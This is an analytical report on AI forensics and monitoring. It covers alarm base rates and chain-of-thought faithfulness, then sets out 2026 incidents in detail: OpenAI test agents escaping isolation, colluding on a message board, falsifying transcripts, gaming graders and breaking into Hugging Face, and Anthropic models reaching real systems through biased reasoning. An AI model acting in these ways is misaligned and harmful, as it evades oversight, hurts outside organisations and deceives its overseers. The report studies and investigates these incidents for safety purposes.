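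The response to an alarm depends on the monitor's job. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that monitors tests of unreleased models. If a model tries to get out of its test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. According to Anthropic, the "auto mode" classifier in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, only denies the dangerous action and gives the agent the reason, and the agent can then try something else. After three denials in a row, the software prompts the user.

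Other monitors work offline, reading transcripts after a run has ended. They are too late to prevent the harm, but they can take the whole run into account.

### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a financial firm's assistant completes a million runs in a month, and 100 of them harm a client. The firm's monitor catches 95 percent of the harmful runs and raises a false alarm on 0.5 percent of the harmless ones.

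| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
| All runs | about 5,100 | about 994,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,100 alarms (1.9 percent) are correct. Harmless runs outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

The alarms may still be worth reviewing. If each review costs 10 euros, the firm spends about 51,000 euros a month, or 540 euros for each harmful run it finds. That is cheap if a typical harmful run costs a client 5,000 euros. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) adds that a high false-alarm rate can be tolerable when it is easy to have the model try again. But if the firm told a regulator that a particular run had cheated a client, with only the alarm as evidence,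 it would be wrong 98 times in 100.

A second filter, like the one Anthropic uses in its offline monitoring, can remove many of the false alarms. If the financial firm added one that cleared 98 percent of the false alarms and kept 90 percent of the true ones, about 86 of the remaining 186 alarms, or 46 percent, would be right. That is still short of "more likely than not", and the filter would have dismissed nine or ten of the harmful runs the firm had caught.

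An alarm is more conclusive when other evidence also points to harm. The monitor is 190 times as likely to flag a harmful run as a harmless one (0.95 / 0.005). Suppose a client has complained about a transfer, and before checking the monitor's log, the investigator puts the probability that the run was harmful at 20 percent, which is odds of 0.25. An alarm multiplies those odds by 190 to give 47.5, a probability of about 98 percent.

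She should be careful with that figure, because the 0.5 percent is an average over all harmless runs, most of which look nothing like a disputed transfer. If the monitor flags 20 percent of harmless transfers that clients later dispute, the ratio falls to 4.75 and the probability to 54 percent. To use an alarm as evidence about one run, she needs the false-alarm rate for similar runs, which a firm can't supply if it measures only the overall rate.

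### Chain of thought as a statement

When the investigator opens a flagged transcript, she mainly wants to know why the agent acted as it did, and the chain of thought often seems to explain it. Korbak and colleagues, some 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argued for reading it. They observe that when models misbehave, their reasons often appear openly in the chain of thought, in remarks such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

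The argument rests partly on the design of almost all leading language models, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each token. If a task needs a longer chain of steps than those layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Some of the reasoning on hard tasks must therefore appear in the text, and people can usually understand it. Models tend to reason in writing on easier tasks too, but they don't have to. A single bank transfer is an easy task, so a document may have influenced the assistant even if the written reasoning never mentions it.

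Researchers have measured how often models disclose such influences. They ask a question with and without a hint at the answer, pick out the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. When Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

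*Lie to Me* (2026) cites a result from Cornish and Rogers, who tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time. An assistant that mistook a false document for useful guidance may therefore fail to acknowledge the document's influence.

When models disclose influences this rarely, the absence of a mention is only weak evidence that there was no influence. Suppose other evidence makes it 75 percent likely that a document prompted a transfer, and the model's reasoning would mention such an influence a quarter of the time. Assume also that the reasoning would never mention the document if it had played no part. Finding no mention then lowers the probability that the document prompted the transfer from 75 to 69 percent. A mention would be much stronger evidence, provided that the model rarely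 names influences that made no difference.

Other experiments test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserted mistakes into the reasoning or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. The models relied heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and little in others. Larger models were less faithful on most tasks. But *Lie to Me* cites later work in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones.

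A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to detect something, such as an intention to misbehave. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking monitorability through legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the steps that lead to the answer). Monitorable text may be enough for safety monitoring, because an alarm only has to point a reviewer to the right run. An investigator who has to explain why the model took an action also needs the text to be faithful.

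Korbak and colleagues warned that monitorability is fragile. New model designs might reason without words, and rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good may make the text a worse guide to its decisions. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) tested one new design by changing the model's input, checking whether its behaviour changed, and asking whether a monitor could tell why from the reasoning. The model was about as monitorable as Google's conventional Gemma, although it wrote less.

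Anthropic said in 2026 that when Claude Opus 4.8 tries to misbehave, the attempt still tends to show in its reasoning. The company had used Opus 4.8 to check about 1,600 transcripts of AI research agents for cheating. It found attempts in 39 and was "cautiously optimistic" that it had caught most of them. But Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. The company tries to avoid this because such training could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. An investigator should therefore ask how a model was trained before relying on its reasoning.

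### Checking the statement against conduct

Anthropic had to revise a finding that rested on reasoning text. In July 2026, it disclosed that three of its models had reached real organisations' systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic said the models had mostly believed these systems were part of a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based solely on what they had written.

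By then, researchers had tested the models' accounts. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. The researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run on its own, and the copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only about 1 percent of the evidence as real.

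The researchers also replayed one of the model's decisions after adding signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent of replays, about as often as before. If the model had been acting because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it hold back more often. However, it mostly stood down when the researchers told it unambiguously that the systems were real.

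Claude Opus 4.7's account held up better. It had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. In replays of that incident, it engaged with the company's system about 69 percent of the time. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to about 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition lowered it to zero. Its conduct therefore depended on whether it thought it had permission, as its reasoning implied. But it did not have permission, and it admitted this whenever the researchers asked who had granted it.

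Replays also weakened one of Anthropic's reasons for cautious optimism. In July, Anthropic had cited an internal research model that stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. The original transcript correctly recorded that the model had stopped, but one run couldn't show whether it usually would.

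Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. Analysis of the model's activations gave weak hints that it had doubts it didn't write down, but Anthropic considers this inconclusive.

The tests also have limits. Rewording a question changed the models' answers, and an edited transcript can't perfectly reproduce the original conditions. Anthropic also relied heavily on language models to grade the results. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict in one condition will probably be too strict in the other. Lynch and colleagues used a model to classify their simulated cases, and they note that their error bars don't cover that model's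 mistakes.

### How monitors and investigators use each other's work

An alarm starts an investigation only if somebody takes it seriously. OpenAI says one of its teams saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but that their significance wasn't apparent to the leaders who later handled the intrusion. At Anthropic, monitors flagged flawed training exercises, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

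This mistake is easy to make because a reviewer at the financial firm who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 98 percent of the time. The firm should therefore require reviewers to record why they dismissed each alarm. Those notes could also become evidence of what the firm knew and when.

Investigators also run monitors over old transcripts, sometimes because no monitor was running at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a gap on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. According to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026), the company had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the conversations it had kept, and people checked 62 that the model had flagged as high-risk. They found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. Anthropic nevertheless said that discovering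 the gap made it more likely that the company had similar problems it didn't know about. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

Findings from investigations help engineers improve monitors. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors on the transcripts of the three July incidents. It would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's biased reasoning misled the monitor too. Anthropic therefore plans to make the monitor more robust.

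Once engineers have adjusted a monitor to catch a particular incident, its success on that incident no longer shows how well it would do on others. Investigators also have to know which version of the monitor was running at the time, and with what threshold. A provider's current monitor may flag a run from March that the version running in March did not, so the flag doesn't prove that the provider ignored an alarm.

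### Scanning millions of runs without a known incident

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began reviewing past security tests for incidents of its own, though it knew of none. The review eventually covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, which involved six runs. Anthropic had identified all three by 24 July. It could reach two of the three affected organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

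It is hard to say whether such a scan counts as forensics. Dehghantanha and Homayoun limit forensics to work that follows an incident. These incidents had already happened, the earliest in April, but nobody at Anthropic knew that when the review began. If the models had done nothing wrong, the same scan would have found nothing to investigate.

The scan is better described as monitoring done late. It applied the same test to every run, whatever the run contained, to find the few that deserved attention. The work became forensic once the staff had picked out six runs and had to establish what each model had done, to whom and why. A hospital makes a similar change when it goes from screening 100,000 healthy people to diagnosing one of them.

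However, a scan can also produce the finding that nothing else happened, which can be challenged in the same way as a finding about one run. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive on 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. He also asked whether anyone had collected and reviewed the network logs, which would not depend on what a model had written.

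In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its review had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reported that this search found the four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* called the search "a forensic exercise". The four incidents involved seven runs, so fewer than one in a million of the transcripts Claude reviewed came from them.

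To defend the claim that there were no others, Anthropic would have to show that the search covered all the relevant transcripts and would have recognised an incident in them. The July review fell short on coverage. Recognition is harder to establish, although the wider search found four known incidents out of four. If it catches any given incident with probability *s*, it finds all four with probability *s*⁴. As with the auditor's clean sample, the 95 percent limit comes from setting that probability to 5 percent:

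*s*⁴ = 0.05

*s* = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

Finding all four known incidents is therefore compatible with a search that misses about half of all incidents. Even this limit assumes that the known incidents were typical and that nobody used them to design the search. If Anthropic planted 100 realistic incident transcripts among the rest and the search found every one, the lower limit on the share of incidents it finds would rise to about 97 percent. Planting transcripts wouldn't reveal incidents in unrecorded runs, but network logs might.

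Anthropic has an interest in finding no more incidents, so outsiders have reason to want its search checked. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement allowed METR to question employees and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it could look for runs that Anthropic's searches had missed.

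## One incident seen by every practice: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The incident that prompted Anthropic to search its old transcripts began as a routine test at OpenAI. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can turn a specified software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what its models could do without them. It ran the agents in an environment that should have cut them off from the internet and from one another.

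The set mistakenly included impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that no agent could solve 30 to 40 percent of the tasks in the intended way. Agents that drew an impossible task often looked for ways to cheat. From 8 July, they left messages for one another on an internal server that OpenAI had set up only to supply software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

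Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, partly with login credentials that other people had left exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

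### The test, the alarms and the missing monitor

A capability evaluation normally produces a score, but this one also left useful evidence about what had gone wrong. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the set but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The chance that a task came up there was therefore much higher if no model had solved it:

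(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one, which is strong evidence that impossible tasks drew agents to the board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to take part the longer it allowed them to reason, so impossible tasks weren't the only influence.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before the intrusion. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run whose agents were communicating through the package server, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

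Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from agents disabled the package server, and a second alarm followed on 5 July. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI deployed a replacement and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had a new message board.

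Both alarms were correct, and each led to a reasonable repair or explanation. An engineer responsible for keeping a server running could consider the job done once the replacement worked. A forensic investigator would also have asked why agents in separate tests were helping one another, and whether a new server would stop them. The people who responded in June knew about the message board, but the leaders of incident response apparently did not.

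OpenAI already used software to monitor the chain of thought of some agents, but it had focused on agents its staff used for coding rather than those in research tests. It says that its current monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents were often very open in their reasoning, with one writing, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

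But OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this intrusion, so the claim is little evidence of how well the system would perform on other intrusions. An alarm also might not have stopped the agents, since the one on 27 June didn't.

OpenAI's new procedure addresses that weakness. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, the run continued although nobody had shown that it was safe. Stopping a test usually does much less harm than an intrusion, so it makes sense to require proof before continuing.

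### How two sets of evidence matched

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, another alarm led OpenAI's responders to agents that were attacking the company's own infrastructure. Nothing yet connected these agents with Hugging Face. While tracing their activity, the responders found an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, where agents had been keeping files. The responders removed the files from public view but preserved them.

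On 20 July they found credentials for Hugging Face among those files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. It had also found the same storage account, and the network name of OpenAI's package server, in its own evidence.

The match was persuasive because the two companies had collected their evidence separately. OpenAI found the credentials without trying to match Hugging Face's account, and Hugging Face had replaced two of them before OpenAI called.

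Each match on its own would have left some doubt. Agents had used credentials that anyone could find online, so an unrelated intruder might conceivably have acquired the same ones. OpenAI concluded from the credentials only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The agents had also used exposed credentials to get into the storage account, so somebody else could have done the same. The name of OpenAI's server was harder to attribute to coincidence. To produce all three matches, an unrelated intruder would have had to take the same credentials, use the same account and leave traces of that server.

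The transcripts later gave further support to Hugging Face's report that it had shut the intruders out on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues found agents remarking around then that their credentials had stopped working.

If OpenAI's responders had simply deleted the files in the outside account, they might have contained the danger just as quickly but lost the connection. The files showed only whose agents were involved, so the responders still had to find out which agents had done what, and why.

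### Three inquiries with different purposes

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions. Like any victim of an intrusion, it needed to know which systems and data the intruders had reached so it could shut them out and repair the damage. It could do that without knowing why an agent had copied a file, which a victim's own records rarely show.

OpenAI had much wider access, including the agents' transcripts, its server records and the models' training history. It wanted to explain the incident, prevent another and restore confidence in its testing. It engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. In the third inquiry, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examined the agents' behaviour.

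| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Establish what the intruders did and shut them out | Explain the incident and prevent another | Understand how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |
| Access | Its own systems | Its own systems, transcripts, models and training records | Transcripts, messages and staff that OpenAI made available |
| Method | Reconstruction of about 17,600 actions | Security investigation, review of past training and tests, new experiments | AI-assisted reading of transcripts, tracing messages to agents, interviews |
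| Main weakness | Little evidence of the agents' reasons | An interest in the outcome | No direct access to OpenAI's systems or the main model |

Agreement between the inquiries isn't always independent confirmation. Wijk and colleagues relied on Hugging Face and OpenAI for some technical details of the intrusion, and OpenAI's report drew partly on METR and Redwood's work. If a date appears in all three accounts, a reader has to check whether each group established it separately or some took it from another.

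None of these inquiries was an audit of OpenAI's response. An auditor might ask whether the staff on call on 27 June followed the company's incident procedure, and whether that procedure was good enough. OpenAI says its internal safety committee and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw the investigation and the repairs. METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess either.

### How METR and Redwood designed their inquiry

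Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. On 29 July, they agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what did OpenAI use them for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
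6. Did separate agents work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The original plan was for two days at its offices, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice in August, for a total of six days. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The return visits mattered because the first set of evidence was small and one-sided. OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they were useful for studying agents that attacked Hugging Face but couldn't show how many agents had the opportunity and stayed out. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. These came from a simple search for agents that had encountered the main message board, whatever they did next.

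The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts in all. From these they could calculate that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined the attack. They couldn't have calculated that figure from the first set of transcripts.

The investigators also had about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. When they put the fragments together, they had about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, plus some they couldn't classify.

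They tested whether the transcripts covered the activity on the board by drawing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity, but they had a record of only a bit over 90 percent of it because many transcripts had gaps.

A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. If the investigators had found the action behind 92 of the messages, for example, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 85 to 96 percent. Because the test started from messages on one board, it also couldn't detect an agent that took part without posting, or a conversation held elsewhere. The investigators found agents exchanging information in other places, but believed this was a small minority of the relevant communication.

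The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions and had only approximate start and end times for each run. Wijk and colleagues had to estimate when each action happened, and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

### Whether the records were reliable

About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious examples, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This claim is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the claim and the finding concern different copies of the records.

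The agents' reasoning helped expose these attempts because they wrote openly about wanting to fool the automatic scoring system and showed little interest in disguising that reasoning. An investigator can't count on other agents writing so openly.

Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. A day earlier, they had gained extensive control of the infrastructure the server ran on. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages, partly because the agents had little reason to, but the investigators had no transcripts from that later period to check against. If somebody had sealed a copy on 13 July, an investigator could have compared the two copies.

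Evidence from before the intrusion was even scarcer. OpenAI had preserved the storage of the package server it took offline on 5 July, and its report includes a message from an agent in May. But Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the server was replaced, and no message board activity from the ten days before the replacement. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps. That may well be true, but this part of the finding depends on OpenAI's assurance.

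### A model that had taken part in the attack

The investigators could not query the main research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible way to prevent further harm, but it also ruled out replays.

Agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but wrote that the results would help the other agents cheat. An investigator with access to the model could replay an agent's decision without the other agents' requests. If the agent still attacked, loyalty to the others would be a poor explanation. Interpretability researchers would also need access to examine the model's internal computations. OpenAI kept copies of the model in restricted storage, so such work remains possible if the company allows it.

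There was also too much material for three people to read in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, with some agents managing large groups of others, and OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in free computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Some of it was wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. During the intrusion, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, with an innocent-looking description. The agent that summarised this episode didn't make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent check the summary, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because other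 agents on the message board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, so copies of it were summarising what other copies had done. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying, but said they couldn't rule it out. They also worried that its summaries might have made the agents look better intentioned or more impressive than they were.

This problem affects some findings more than others. Counting messages needs no language model, but deciding what an agent intended takes interpretation, and the result can depend heavily on the instructions for judging it. At least 20 percent of the agents met the investigators' strict definition of interest in altering transcripts, while some earlier estimates with looser criteria came to about 50 percent.

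The three researchers checked what they could by hand but still had to defer substantially to the AI agents. Another developer's model could repeat the analysis, which would reveal errors that the two models don't share. The investigators could also mix in transcripts whose contents they already knew and measure how often the agents misread them.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI wrote that the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scoring system worked.

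The investigators report that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the required answers. They didn't submit them because they believed a second check would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended method. They hoped that material on Hugging Face would help them get past this check. OpenAI hadn't included one, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

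The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If agents were looking for solutions, keeping solutions out of reach would remove much of the reason for the intrusion. It would do little to stop agents that already had the answers and were trying to fool the scoring system. The investigators' explanation fits the timing better, but it need not apply to all 700 agents. Some may have been looking for solutions, while others may have joined because agents they were working with asked them to.

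A forensic report on a group this large should therefore state how many agents each explanation covers. METR and Redwood supported their account with the board's messages and the agents' reasoning, but they couldn't test it on the main model.

### OpenAI's control over the questions and the text

OpenAI limited the outside inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day, and the end date because that was when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. Those limits are reasonable for an account of the intrusion, but they left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May, which could help explain where the behaviour came from, and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until 19 July.

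The agreement also excluded the extent of the damage, the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. An outside inquiry with these limits can be accurate about the agents but leave the company's conduct largely unexamined.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30 in the original wording, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. Readers can't check the paraphrases against the original passages, and exact wording matters when the dispute is about what an agent meant.

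Wijk and colleagues were open about these limits. They said at the start of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They took no payment beyond the computing credits, and OpenAI repeatedly gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. They considered the exercise an excellent precedent.

The investigators also disclosed that OpenAI had commented on the report's emphasis and tone as well as its accuracy. They knew that their work might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and wrote that this consideration had affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but they stood by their substantive conclusions.

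There is no reason to think that the METR and Redwood investigators hid a finding. But a company that can decline to invite investigators back has influence over them, even if it never threatens to use it. An accident board that can demand evidence doesn't have to protect its access in the same way. The METR and Redwood investigators reached their own conclusions, but they were much less independent in their choice of questions and evidence.

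### What METR had wanted to ask

METR had published its proposal for independent investigations a day before the agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to trace misbehaviour back to training and to ask whether agents had deceived people, colluded or might have gone further in other circumstances.

Six of the seven questions that OpenAI accepted closely resemble ones in the proposal. Three important subjects were missing:

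- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful under different conditions
- how the behaviour arose during training, and what could correct it.

There were already signs of a pattern. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May. According to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, Reuters later reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose that incident until Reuters reported it.

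Investigators would need to run the main model in carefully isolated tests to find out whether the agents would have gone further. They can't tell from an agent's willingness to copy private code whether it would also have deleted the code if doing so had helped it pass.

OpenAI investigated the training itself by reviewing past reasoning and actions, and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the main model. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original anyway, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

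Agents also increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch, especially when the tools they expected were missing or broken. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of earlier training that rewarded agents for working together through an approved tool.

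This explanation deserves some credit because OpenAI blames its own training, which it says rewarded the conduct that later caused the intrusion. But OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier produced by a rare combination of events, which is a more convenient conclusion for the company. We would expect the rise during training if the rewards were responsible, though other changes in the same period could have contributed. OpenAI could test this by repeating part of the training without rewards for cheating and giving the resulting model the same impossible tasks.

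METR and Redwood didn't see OpenAI's report before publishing their own, and their agreement didn't cover its claims. Readers therefore have an outside account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of how training led them to do it.

### Anthropic's four incidents and the agreement with METR

OpenAI's agents broke through the controls meant to isolate them. In the tests that led to Anthropic's four incidents, a configuration error had left Claude connected to the internet.

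Anthropic's September assessment also used replays, which METR and Redwood lacked in the OpenAI case. The replays led Anthropic to revise its account of what the models had believed, but outsiders had not yet checked the results.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026) reports that all four incidents arose in tests with the same outside partner. Anthropic attributed the gap in its first search partly to pressure to disclose incidents quickly, which had led it to rely on AI agents that missed many of the relevant transcripts.

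The early work at OpenAI had a similar weakness, since METR and Redwood wrote their first two private reports using only 285 selected transcripts. Affected organisations can't wait months for a warning, so investigators will have to revise some early findings. The first notice should focus on what happened and whom it affected, and leave out firm claims about motive until somebody has tested them.

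Anthropic's agreement with METR offers more time and access than the OpenAI inquiry had. Both sides can agree to extend the initial eight weeks, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information. These terms, together with METR's access to transcripts from other periods, would make it easier to look for a broader pattern. An answer about training would also require suitable data and perhaps new experiments.

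The assessment leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported while testing Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic plans to assess those transcripts too.

Generous access also doesn't guarantee a detailed public report. In November 2026, METR published a separate study of how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR had worked with internal data for about 11 weeks, but that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

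The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear that the November study is not METR's report on the hacking incidents, which had apparently not appeared by then. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, they ended on 4 November, the day before METR published the November study.

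## Whether AI forensics is a field of its own

The people who investigated the Hugging Face intrusion were mostly security staff and AI researchers. They preserved files, matched records from two companies and questioned witnesses, using skills they had learned in other jobs. AI forensics may need its own training and standards, or it may be a task that people from existing fields can share.

### The argument for a separate field

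Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that AI forensics borrows from several mature fields but can't be reduced to any of them. Their argument amounts to four premises:

1. AI forensics asks a distinct question: what did a system do on a particular occasion, and why?
2. Its findings have to withstand outside challenge.
3. Its investigators have restricted access to the system.
4. No existing practice combines these three features.

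Detectives and accident investigators were asking the question in the first premise long before AI existed. *Digital Investigation Techniques* (Lyle, Guttman and colleagues, 2022), a review of the science behind digital forensics, compares searching a server farm to searching a farm with barns and outbuildings. It concludes that digital and physical investigations have the same goals, which are to identify who was involved and what they did.

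The method of investigation can be different in AI forensics. Lyle and colleagues point out that examining a hard drive doesn't create information that wasn't there before. But replaying a client's request 40 times produces 40 results that didn't exist until the investigator ran the model. This approach still has a precedent in malware analysis, from which Baggili and Behzadan took the idea of testing suspect models in a controlled environment. However, an ordinary program usually does the same thing each time under the same conditions, while an AI model may not.

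Most findings never reach a court or a regulator, which is an obvious objection to the second premise. But even if the financial firm compensates its client and nobody disputes the cause, the firm couldn't have known that when it began investigating, so it had to collect evidence as if somebody would object. This requirement separates forensics from debugging but not from auditing, because auditors also have to defend their conclusions.

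The third premise, that access is restricted, doesn't hold for every investigation, since police with a warrant may get everything they ask for. Even a provider can't recover a context window that no one saved, but historians also lack full access to the past, so restricted access is a poor way to identify a field.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is fairly convincing if we consider only the four neighbouring practices. An auditor may face challenges and have little access, but she takes her question from her criteria. An interpretability researcher may explain a single event, but she doesn't usually prepare for an opponent.

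But digital forensics already combines all three features. An examiner may have to reconstruct a fraud for a court from a phone she can't unlock. Dehghantanha and Homayoun reply that the established standards don't describe evidence such as model weights, prompts and retrieved documents in detail. Yet they conclude that those standards need extensions for AI, which is an argument for a new branch of digital forensics. Phones and cloud services also brought unfamiliar evidence, and digital forensics added a branch for each.

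### Three ways to classify it

Baggili and Behzadan call AI forensics "a new discipline under AI safety" and, later in the same paper, a subfield of digital forensics. The two descriptions are compatible if safety researchers contribute their knowledge of how models fail and forensic examiners contribute their methods for handling evidence.

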